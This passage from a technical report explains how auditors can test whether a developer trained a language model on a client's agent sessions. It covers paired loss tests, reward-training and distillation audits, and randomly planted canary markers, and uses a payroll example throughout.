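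Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one would enter training. They then repeated AI2's mid-training with the same data in the same order, except that the chosen documents replaced about 0.2% of it. For comparison, they used AI2's own released run, which shows what the model would have been like without those documents.

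For each document *d*, the gain τ(*d*) is its average log-probability per token under the new model minus its average under the twin. The estimated effect of training on a document is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\tau(a_i)-\tau(b_i)\bigr),$$

where *N* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ is the document in pair *i* that entered training and *b*ᵢ is its partner. Subtracting the partner's gain removes changes that affected both documents, such as a general improvement on physics papers.

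The main results use 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document in each pair was chosen to appear once in training. The effect was 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

Yet the test identified individual documents poorly. With the twin as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the test caught only 3.8% of members. If 5% of the suspected documents had been members, only 17% of the documents it flagged would have been members.

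Training on groups of documents was much easier to detect. A paired test, which checks whether the chosen documents gained more than their partners on average, needed only 13 pairs to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| AI2's run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
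| The published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (raw loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

An outside auditor would usually have to settle for the earlier checkpoint as a reference, if the developer has released one. The developer could repeat the update without the disputed sessions to produce a reference close to the one in the second row.

### How the evidence adds up

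The AUC alone is enough for a rough estimate of how many pairs an auditor needs. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread, and let *d* be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.767 gives *d*/√2 = 0.729, so *d* is about 1.03.

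Now subtract each non-member's score from its partner's. The difference has an average of 1.03 and a standard deviation of √2, because it carries the noise of both documents. The average is therefore about 0.73 standard deviations above zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.73}\right)^2\approx 11.6,$$

or 12 pairs. Banaei and colleagues measured the standardized difference directly as 0.71, which gives their figure of 13. With the published checkpoint as the reference it was only 0.27, and the same formula gives about 85 pairs, close to the 87 they report.

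The normal curves are less accurate at the extremes. They predict that the test would catch about 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but it caught only 3.8%. One reason is that arXiv papers the model had not trained on scored unusually high. A single threshold had to be high enough to exclude them, and StackExchange posts rarely reached it. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test caught 16.5% of members overall, including 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the overall figure to 31.4%.

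Single agent records might therefore be testable if they are short and formulaic, as many StackExchange posts are, and if the auditor has similar records to set the threshold. Long transcripts are less promising. On arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper added only 0.003. The effect of training varies between papers, and scoring more of the same paper doesn't average out that variation. An auditor with a limited budget should score more sessions before scoring more of each one.

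### Repetition, decay and later training

Developers often train on the same data more than once, which makes it easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These rates are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. The payroll session would likewise be easier to detect if a developer trained on it several times.

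The trace fades as the model trains on other data. Banaei and colleagues scored checkpoints along the run and found that the effect fell to 68% of its peak within 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

This decay was not visible at the final checkpoint, where early and late documents both ended at about 0.018. Documents from the first 4,000 updates peaked at 0.0843, because the model was learning quickly then, but kept only 21% of that peak. Documents from after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 and kept 82%. Under a different learning-rate schedule, the early documents might have ended much lower than the late ones. An auditor who can choose among checkpoints should test the first one after the suspected training.

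Post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, removed little of the effect. Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full procedure, which includes fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. About 89% of the average effect would have remained in the released version of the assistant. The scores also became noisier, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The standardized difference was then 0.55, so by the formula above the paired test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13. The documents with the strongest traces before post-training often didn't have the strongest traces afterward, which is another reason to rely on groups of documents.

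The auditor's copy of a record may also differ in format from the developer's. In a side experiment, the model trained on papers in LaTeX. When Banaei and colleagues scored the same papers as text extracted from PDFs, the effect was only about 35% as large, with a margin of error from 10% to 53%. The payroll client might have a readable export of the session, while the developer trained on a version with different tags, line breaks and tool-call syntax. The auditor should ask for the developer's format before concluding that there is no trace.

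### When the comparison creates the result

Every number so far depends on the non-members being comparable to the members. If the two groups differ in date, topic or style, a test can tell them apart without detecting training.

Many published benchmarks have this flaw. According to Shi and colleagues, the widely used WikiMIA takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. A program could do well on it by looking for recent names and events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that methods with no access to the model can far outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own members and non-members, the AUCs of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42.

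Slightly edited copies aren't safe non-members either. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* changed one word in each of 92 sentences from famous novels. The models preferred the original in more than 90% of cases, and by about the same margin whether it had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, because the author's own word fits better than the substitute. If an auditor rewrote a few words of the payroll transcript and the model preferred the original, that would be weak evidence that it had trained on the transcript.

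The choice of comparison texts can also inflate a result that is partly real. On twelve famous lines that the model had certainly seen, a loss test had an AUC of 0.83 against lightly edited versions and 0.94 against newly written modern sentences. Both comparisons used the same model and the same twelve lines, though the set is too small to measure the difference precisely.

A subtler problem is that training on related data can improve a model on text it never saw. In the OLMo 2 experiment, about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and the model improved by an average of 0.0421 per token on arXiv papers it had not been trained on. Training on a particular arXiv paper added another 0.0232 per token on that paper. An auditor who looked only at the gain over the twin would have counted the improvement on untrained papers as evidence of membership, even though it was larger than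 the effect of membership itself.

More data makes the auditor more confident in this error, because averaging over more records removes random noise but not a systematic difference between the groups. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

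### Finding fair non-members for agent logs

Agent logs seem especially prone to this problem. Sessions from one product share a system prompt, tool names, error messages and often whole files. If the developer trained with permission on another client's payroll sessions, this client's transcript would become more probable too. Comparing it with web pages or customer-service chats would then produce a false accusation.

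The non-members should be sessions from the same client and the same kind of task as the members, recorded with the same version of the tools. Permitted training on similar work would then raise both groups' scores by about the same amount, and the paired test would cancel out the increase.

Dates are harder to control for. Wang and colleagues build fair comparisons by using text that a model saw just before a checkpoint as members and text it would see just afterward as non-members. This works because their training data are in random order, but agent sessions usually arrive in order of date. If the developer trained on May's sessions and July's are used as non-members, the two groups could also differ in software release or in the tasks they contain.

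A classifier trained only on word counts can reveal a bad comparison. Shi and colleagues trained one to guess membership, and on their matched data its average AUC was 0.50, the chance level expected of a fair comparison. An auditor can train one on two sets of sessions. If it can tell them apart, a difference in the language model's scores might also come from the wording rather than from membership. If it can't, that is reassuring but doesn't prove the comparison is fair, because word counts miss differences such as how hard the sessions are to predict.

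The strongest design randomly assigns sessions in advance to be shared or withheld. A client could run pairs of similar sessions on its own computers, send a randomly chosen one from each pair to the developer, and keep the other. This requires a model that the client can host, because the developer of a hosted service receives every session, and someone would have to verify which ones stayed out of training. Randomly planted markers avoid this problem because the auditor can use markers that were never planted as the non-members.

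### Single steps or whole sessions

An agent transcript has many steps, so the auditor also has to decide what to test. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the options on models that control robots. These models take a camera image and an instruction and produce a movement. They are trained on demonstrations, or trajectories, which are long sequences of observations and actions, like agent sessions.

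Peng and colleagues count a trajectory of *T* steps as a member if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m(z_t)\ge\rho,$$

where *m*(*z*ₜ) is 1 if the model trained on step *t* and 0 if it did not, and ρ is a chosen cutoff. The cutoff matters for agents because developers often edit transcripts. With ρ = 1, the payroll session would not count as a member if the developer dropped a single step. With a very low ρ, it might count because the developer kept a few routine commands. A rule that forbids training on "a session" needs to say how much of one it means.

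Peng and colleagues score a whole trajectory by averaging the scores of its steps. For OpenVLA, one of their robot models, the average log-probability of the recorded action gave an AUC of 0.81 for single steps and 0.9999 for whole trajectories. This gain is plausible, since averaging about 18 steps would be enough to produce it if the steps were independent and their scores normally distributed.

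These conditions favored detection, because each model trained on only about 200 demonstrations and went through them many times. The OpenVLA models used LoRA, so adapters can carry a very strong trace of their training data when it is repeated enough, even though Ilić and colleagues found low detection rates for them.

Peng and colleagues also tested single steps without using probabilities, by comparing the movement OpenVLA produced with the recorded one. The average AUC was 0.92. For a coding agent, an auditor could similarly replay the payroll session up to each step and check whether the model proposes the recorded command. That would be useful with an API that returns only text. But a competent model may choose the same command because it is the right one, so the auditor would still need matched sessions for comparison. The auditor would also need the original instructions. When Peng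 and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's instructions with a generic question, a test based on the model's confidence in its own actions fell to chance.

Whole sessions are therefore the better unit for most audits, and the auditor should count sessions rather than steps when calculating a p-value. The steps of one session share a client, a task and a set of files, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Two hundred steps from the payroll session therefore count as one session. The 13 pairs in the OLMo 2 calculation are separate comparisons, so each one counts.

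## Membership inference when experience was learned by reward or distillation

The tests in the previous section look for a transcript whose words the model learned to imitate. Training by reward or distillation doesn't teach the model to reproduce the transcript, so the auditor has to check what the model does when given the task again.

This changes what counts as a member. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers training with formal privacy guarantees, defines a training record as a problem and the reference answer that a program checks against. By that definition, the payroll task is the record, and the client's transcript is only one attempt at it.

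### Why the transcript's loss stops being informative

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer moves the weights along the gradient

$$g_{\text{SFT}}=\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}),$$

where *q* is the task and *y* is the recorded answer. The answer is the same on every pass, so each pass makes the same tokens more probable and lowers the loss on them.

Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes during training. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the model writes a group of *G* answers to each task. Each answer gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

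$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The gradient is then

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

where *o*ᵢ is the *i*-th answer and |*o*ᵢ| is its length in tokens. GRPO often includes a second term that pulls the model back toward the earlier checkpoint.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the payroll export and two succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. One success might pad the field with a library function and the other with a formatting string, and training makes both more probable. The wording in the client's transcript becomes more probable only to the extent that it resembles these successful attempts. In the next round, the model writes eight new attempts. If all eight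 attempts in a round succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the weight update.

A tool trained on live use, like Cursor's Composer, is an intermediate case. The user's session is one of the sampled attempts, so training raises or lowers the probability of the model's recorded actions. But the change depends on the reward and may happen only once, because the next update uses new sessions. The experiments below all use fixed sets of tasks, so they don't show how strong a trace this would leave.

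In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how badly text-based tests do after reward training. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics using GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that skips tasks on which every attempt gets the same result. Across 13 versions of existing tests, the AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Scoring the trained model's newly generated answers instead of the reference answer made little difference.

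Text used in reward training can sometimes be recovered from the model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes 100,000 samples from a model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Some of them reproduced training questions and answers word for word. Those data are public, however, so the base model may have learned the same questions in pretraining. If a model recites a client's private task, that is strong evidence that its developer trained on the task, but it doesn't show at which stage.

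### Comparing success and behavior across checkpoints

Liu and colleagues' own test, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), compares how the earlier and later checkpoints handle the same task. The auditor needs both checkpoints, their token probabilities and a program that checks answers. For the payroll task, that program could be a copy of the receiving system's file check.

The auditor gives the task to each checkpoint eight times, with the memory store disconnected, and records how often each succeeds. Next comes the drift in behavior. For every token in the later checkpoint's answers, let ρ be the earlier checkpoint's probability for that token divided by the later checkpoint's. The drift on task *q* is

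$$\text{drift}(q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\bigl(\rho_{i,t}-\log\rho_{i,t}-1\bigr),$$

where *N* is the number of answers. A token adds nothing if the two checkpoints give it the same probability. If the probability has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, ρ is 0.5 and the token adds 0.19. The auditor also calculates how much more probable the answers have become overall, with and without an adjustment for how well they compress. Finally, a classifier that has learned from tasks of known membership combines these measurements into one score.

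The score would probably be high if the earlier checkpoint got the payroll export right in one of eight attempts, and the later one got it right in seven and was far more likely to produce the padding code. The table shows how much the result depends on what the earlier checkpoint could already do.

| Model and algorithm | AUC, all tasks | Both checkpoints always succeeded | Both always failed | All other tasks |
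|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

DIBA's overall AUC is around 0.8, but it is near chance on tasks that the earlier checkpoint had mastered. When all eight attempts at a task succeed, their advantages are zero, so they contribute nothing to the policy gradient. A capable agent probably succeeds at much of its daily work on the first attempt, and DIBA can't show whether the developer included those tasks in training.

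These models went through their training tasks 60 times. DIBA was close to chance early in training and improved as success on the training tasks rose further above success on held-out ones. In a tool-use test that is closer to an agent's work, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to call functions with the right arguments in only two passes, and the AUC was still about 0.70. At that AUC, by the calculation for matched pairs in the previous section, an auditor needs about 23 pairs of tasks to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

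DIBA's false alarms were mostly easy tasks on which the model had improved by training on other tasks. Agent work is prone to this error, because permitted training on another client's exports could also raise success on this client's. The drift measure helps reduce such errors. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, drift was the strongest single measurement, while the later checkpoint's success rate caught almost no members despite having the best AUC. With all measurements combined, DIBA caught between 7% and 15% of members at that rate on the mathematics tasks. Those tests had only 508 tasks, though, so a single false alarm would push the false-positive rate above 0.1%.

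An outside auditor would also have difficulty training the classifier, which has to learn from tasks the developer is known to have used. Tasks the auditor planted in advance would work. Without them, the auditor can train a stand-in model and build the classifier on that. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this worked fairly well between the 3B and 7B models, but much less well when the stand-in was trained with GRPO and the audited model with DAPO, or the reverse.

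### Testing how fixed the answer has become

Some auditors will have no earlier checkpoint. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a test that needs only the later one. It relies on the observation that reward training narrows a model's behavior, so on a task it has practiced, the model keeps returning to the solution that earned the reward.

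Their measure is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})\log p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here *v* runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and higher when several tokens are plausible. Low entropy alone isn't enough, because after reward training it appears on unfamiliar tasks as well. Tao and colleagues therefore ask the model to solve the task, show it that solution and ask for a different one. They record the entropy at each token of both answers and compare the two sequences:

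$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two sequences have the same shape, and the second factor lowers the score if the answers differ in length. For example, suppose one short answer has entropies of 1.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and another has 1.0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. With a zero added to the shorter sequence, the cosine is 0.96, and multiplying by 3/4 for the difference in length gives a score of 0.72. A high score suggests that the model keeps following the same path.

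On two 7-billion-parameter models, this test, called Self-Critique, averaged AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 over four sets of mathematics and logic problems. Existing methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. Self-Critique can work with only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which some APIs return. However, two of the four sets are single years of the AIME mathematics competition, with only 30 problems each, half of them in training. An AUC of 0.72 from 15 members and 15 non-members has a standard error of about 0.09.

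The payroll task would also be hard to test this way. The receiving system accepts only one format, so even a model that had never trained on the task might struggle to produce a different repair.

With access to the weights, an auditor can look for the same rigidity in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes the input. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, write several questions similar to the suspect one and blank out the key information in each. They then measure how the activations respond at every layer:

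- How far the activations move when the information disappears, relative to the similar questions. If the suspect question moves them by 5.0, and the similar ones move them by 4.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measure is 2.
- Whether they move in the same direction as they do for the similar questions.
- How much they vary across paraphrases of the blanked question. Less variation suggests memorization.

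LaRA compares each measure with its usual value on questions known to be outside the training data, and averages the results over all layers. Gwak and colleagues tested it on three released models whose reward-training data are public.

| Released model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity (a loss test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| OLMo | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

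None of the three tests did well on every model, and the comparison is doubtful. Each AUC comes from 30 members and 30 non-members. The members are olympiad-level problems from the models' own training sets, while the non-members all come from the 2026 AIME, so a test could separate the groups by source or style. The loss test's AUC of 0.73 on LIMR suggests this happened, because Tao and colleagues found perplexity close to chance on most of their problem sets. Another likelihood test scored 0.26 on LIMR, meaning it usually ranked non-members above members. An auditor could use LaRA to choose which tasks to examine further, but these results don't support a claim that a model trained on any particular task.

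### Distillation from a teacher that sees the memory

On-policy distillation, in which only the teacher sees the payroll note, is probably the closest match to teaching a model from its own memory store. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues test for membership in a similar arrangement, where the teacher sees a reference answer instead of a note. They trained five small models separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming, giving 15 models to audit. Training used each record about four to eight times.

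The student is never trained to predict the reference answer, so the loss on that answer is weak evidence of membership. On one of the mathematics models, plain loss had an AUC of 0.516. EZ-MIA, which works well after ordinary fine-tuning, scored between 0.47 and 0.56 across the 15 models.

Having the model write new answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. The average loss on fresh answers from the same mathematics model had an AUC of 0.502. One reason is that training on other records makes many of the same tokens more probable. Another is that the effect of one record is concentrated in a small share of the tokens, so averaging over the whole answer obscures it.

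Lu and colleagues' test, Leaky, deals with both problems. The auditor shows the audited model the task and the reference answer and has it write eight new answers. The auditor then removes the reference answer from the context and scores each token under the audited model and under eight reference models, which had the same kind of training without the suspect records. The gap at token *t* of answer *i* is

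$$d_{i,t}=\log p_{\text{audited}}(y_{i,t})-\max_{1\le k\le 8}\log p_k(y_{i,t}),$$

so it is positive only if the audited model gives the token a higher probability than every reference model does. In the mathematics example, this happened at 7% of tokens. The score for the record is the average of

$$\max(d_{i,t},0)-0.04\,\max(-d_{i,t},0)$$

over the tokens of each answer, and then over the eight answers.

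Giving negative gaps a small weight can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a member's answer has gaps of 0.60, −0.10, −0.40 and −0.50, and a non-member's has four gaps of −0.05. The member's plain average is −0.10, below the non-member's −0.05, but its Leaky score is 0.14, above the non-member's −0.002.

The weight of 0.04 offsets the lead a model would have by chance. Nine models that never saw a record will still assign it different log-probabilities, and each will sometimes assign the highest. If these log-probabilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a model's expected lead over the other eight is about 4% of its expected shortfall, so subtracting 4% of the shortfall cancels the chance lead on average. Across the 15 models, the average AUC was 0.658 with all gaps weighted equally, 0.843 with negative gaps dropped, and 0.875 with negative gaps weighted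 by 0.04.

Lu and colleagues also ran the existing tests in their usual form on each model, and the best of these averaged 0.614. Much of Leaky's advantage comes from the fresh answers, since the best existing test reached 0.826 when it scored them too. At a 1% false-positive rate, Leaky identified 46.5% of members on average. If 5% of the suspected records had been members, about 71% of the records it flagged at that threshold would have been members, compared with 17% in the OLMo 2 experiment.

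Training reference models takes much more compute than using the earlier checkpoint, but the earlier checkpoint doesn't work as a substitute here. On the fresh answers from the mathematics model, comparing with the earlier checkpoint gave an AUC of 0.513, while comparing with the average of the trained reference models gave 0.853. To train the reference models, the auditor needs the starting model, the teacher, the training settings and similar records that the developer didn't use. The payroll client would have none of the first three unless the developer supplied them. The records don't have to match the developer's data exactly. In the mathematics tests, Leaky's AUCs fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88 when the reference models learned from a different mathematics dataset.

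Leaky also has a version for interfaces that return only text, though it still needs reference models. The auditor sends the task with the beginning of an answer and checks whether the model's next token matches the one in the answer. A position counts as evidence of membership when the audited model predicts the token and none of the reference models does. This version achieved AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85 and required roughly 4,000 to 8,000 requests per record.

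Training LoRA adapters instead of all the weights weakens the signal, as it did in the earlier tests. On the smallest Qwen model, it lowered the AUC from 0.85–0.97 to 0.65–0.79, depending on the subject. Differentially private training lowered the AUC to near chance.

Most of these experiments used a teacher larger than the student. A developer consolidating an agent's memory might well use a copy of the same model as the teacher, a setting that *OP-Print* (2026) also studies. Lu and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the starting model.

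| Training steps | AUC, model teaches itself | AUC, larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 75 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, Leaky identified 15% of members after 100 steps when the model was its own teacher and 45% when the teacher was a larger model. Single records are therefore hard to identify after self-distillation, but with an AUC of 0.70, a test of the whole collection again needs about 23 matched pairs.

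Each of these reference answers belongs to one problem, whereas a lesson in an agent's notes, such as the one about padding fields, might come from several clients and apply to many tasks. If the reference models learned the same lesson from someone else's sessions, they would also make the padding code more probable, and the gap would shrink. Leaky would then correctly find no trace specific to the payroll client, even though the developer had trained on that client's note.

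### What activations hold and what outputs express

A model could also hold traces of a record that its output probabilities barely express. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues separate the two. They feed a model the text of a reference solution and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each next token from the activations at one layer. They also apply the model's own output layer directly to those activations. The two scores are

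$$D=\ell_{\text{freq}}-\ell_{\text{probe}},\qquad U=\ell_{\text{freq}}-\ell_{\text{output}},$$

where each ℓ is an average loss and ℓ_freq is the loss from guessing by token frequency alone. *D* measures the information that the activations hold about the text, and *U* measures how much of it the model's output layer can use. With invented losses of 6.0 from guessing, 3.0 from the probe and 4.0 from the output layer, *D* is 3.0 and *U* is 2.0. To find the effect of membership, Dai and colleagues subtract the change in each score for non-members from the change for members.

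Supervised fine-tuning raised both scores more for members than for non-members, and more passes widened the difference. Dai and colleagues also tested a version of the auditing method from *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026). The auditor trains the suspect model further, with a reward for reconstructing the candidate text, to try to bring out whatever the weights already contain. This produced a difference between members and non-members of about 0.2 in *U* at the final layer, but no comparable difference in *D*. The extra training seems to have exposed an existing trace rather than created one. Those models had first learned the members by supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a task learned by reward.

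Dai and colleagues tested reward training in a separate experiment. They mixed 64 member problems into 640 training problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and held out 64 similar problems. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the written solution. For comparison, they trained the same model on the solutions by supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | AUC of the loss test |
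|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.661 |
| Supervised, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reward, one pass | 0.493 |
| Reward, two passes | 0.494 |

The model's behavior did change after training. The share of attempts it solved rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on member problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-member problems. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9), and more than half of that growth came from the decline on non-member problems. An auditor who tested only the member problems would have seen a gain of 2.9 points and might have dismissed it.

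After two passes, the loss on the written solutions rose by 0.56 per token for members and by about the same amount for non-members. An auditor who compared the payroll transcript's loss under two checkpoints could see the same rise and wrongly conclude that the developer had left the task out of training. Looking inside the model would not have helped much either, since the membership effects on *D* and *U* in the deep layers were only 0.002 and 0.028, compared with 0.042 and 0.182 after supervised training.

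Five of the 64 members were in the training run but never produced a nonzero advantage, so they contributed no reward-based updates to the weights. A rule against training on a client's sessions should specify whether including such sessions is a violation, because only the training records could reveal it.

### What a negative loss test is worth

Suppose the auditor runs a paired loss test on the payroll client's sessions and finds nothing. The test detects supervised training 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Suppose also that it detects training by reward or distillation no more often than it raises false alarms, which is close to what Dai and colleagues found for reward.

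Suppose that before the test, an auditor assigns a 50% chance to no training on these sessions, 25% to supervised training, and 25% to reward or distillation. The probability of a negative result is 0.95 with no training on the sessions, 0.20 with supervised training, and 0.95 with reward or distillation. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives chances of 62%, 7%, and 31%. The chance of supervised training has fallen from 25% to 7%, but the chance that the developer used the sessions in some way has fallen only from 50% to 38%.

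Testing more sessions helps only if the loss gives some signal about membership. The paired test would need around 390 pairs at an AUC of 0.55, which is about what plain loss reached on the medical models in *Leaky Students*, and no number of pairs would be enough at an AUC of 0.50.

If the developer can prove that the update used only supervised fine-tuning on text, the auditor starts instead with a 33% chance that the sessions were used, and the same negative result lowers it to 10%. Without that proof, the auditor can fairly report that the model shows no sign of having learned to imitate the transcripts. To clear the developer of training on the sessions, the auditor would also need to test the model's behavior on tasks that the earlier checkpoint could not do reliably.

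## Markers planted in an agent's memory

Membership tests on ordinary sessions need non-members that closely match the members. These are hard to find after the fact, but an auditor who plans ahead can create them using canaries. A canary is a marker that the auditor chooses at random and plants in data, so that its later appearance in a model shows that the data were used.

Suppose the payroll client wants to know whether the developer trains on its agent's memory store. The client draws a code at random from the 1,000 between 000 and 999, gets 417, and tells the agent to use it as the batch code for test exports. The agent saves this instruction in its memory store. Months later, an auditor disconnects the store, asks the model for the client's test batch code, and records the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes.

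The model may rank some codes, such as 123 or 007, higher for reasons unrelated to the client. But the draw gave every code the same chance of being planted, so if the notes never influenced the model, 417 is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking. The other 999 codes are therefore an unbiased set of non-members to compare it with.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure the false-positive rate of an ordinary membership test on a large commercial model, because that would require retraining the model without the disputed record. Random markers avoid this problem because the randomness in the test comes from the auditor's selection of markers, whose odds are known exactly.

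### The rank test

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model never learned from the marked data:

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m},$$

where *m* is the number of unplanted markers and *b* is the number of these that score at least as high as the planted one. If 417 scores highest, *p* is 1/1,000, the lowest value this list allows. If 11 other codes score at least as high, *p* is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

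The client can plant several markers, each drawn from its own list. Suppose five of them give p-values of 0.012, 0.08, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.35. Only two are below 0.05, but Fisher's method combines all five. With *P* as the product of *k* p-values, the combined value is

$$p_{\text{all}}=P\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(-\ln P)^j}{j!}.$$

Here *P* is 0.0000028 and the combined p-value is 0.0044. The five results count separately even if all the markers were in one session, unlike the scores of a session's ordinary steps, because the client made five separate draws.

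A random choice between two options can serve as a marker. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, added a random label, A or B, to each patient record and deliberately overtrained a small model on 1,000 of the records. They scored the model on each patient from −1 (full confidence in the wrong label) to 1 (full confidence in the right one). The average was 0.969 for patients in the training data and −0.002 for 28,560 others. The model was often confident about the others too, but it was wrong as often as it was right. A client could flip a coin in each of 20 sessions to choose between two harmless file names. If the model later favored the chosen name for 15 of the sessions, the p-value would be 0.02.

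The guarantee holds only if the client draws the marker uniformly at random and the draw doesn't affect anything else the developer might train on. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition by imagining that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still rank that name above the alternatives, because it would have trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books. Similarly, if the client's contractor published a script containing 417, the model could learn the code without training on the agent's memory.

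The client should also record the lists, the draws and the test question before training, for example by giving an independent party a hash of them. Otherwise the developer could object that the client picked the marker after seeing which codes scored well.

### Copying, following a cue and recalling

A model can train on a marker many times without this test detecting it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples whose target response always contained a four-digit code. In some examples the input also showed the code, while in others it contained an encoded version or had the code blanked out. The loss covered only the response, as is usual in fine-tuning.

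They measured the result as exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2 r,$$

where *N* is the number of possible codes and *r* is the planted code's rank. This is the rank test on another scale, since *p* equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure. According to *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), the median exposure under random guessing is about 1. With 10,000 codes, the maximum is 13.29.

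In one experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify banking queries. The code was always hidden during the test. When the training input showed the code, the median exposure was still below 1.2 (p > 0.43) after 64 repetitions. When the training input had the code blanked out, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. Encoded inputs generally gave results in between.

The model trained with visible codes had learned to copy. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in its input, it produced the new one every time. They recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced. If an auditor puts code 582 in the context and the model answers 582, it is copying. If the context contains an encoded 582 and the model decodes it, it is following a cue. The model is recalling the marker only if it favors 417, the planted code, when the context contains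 no code or cue.

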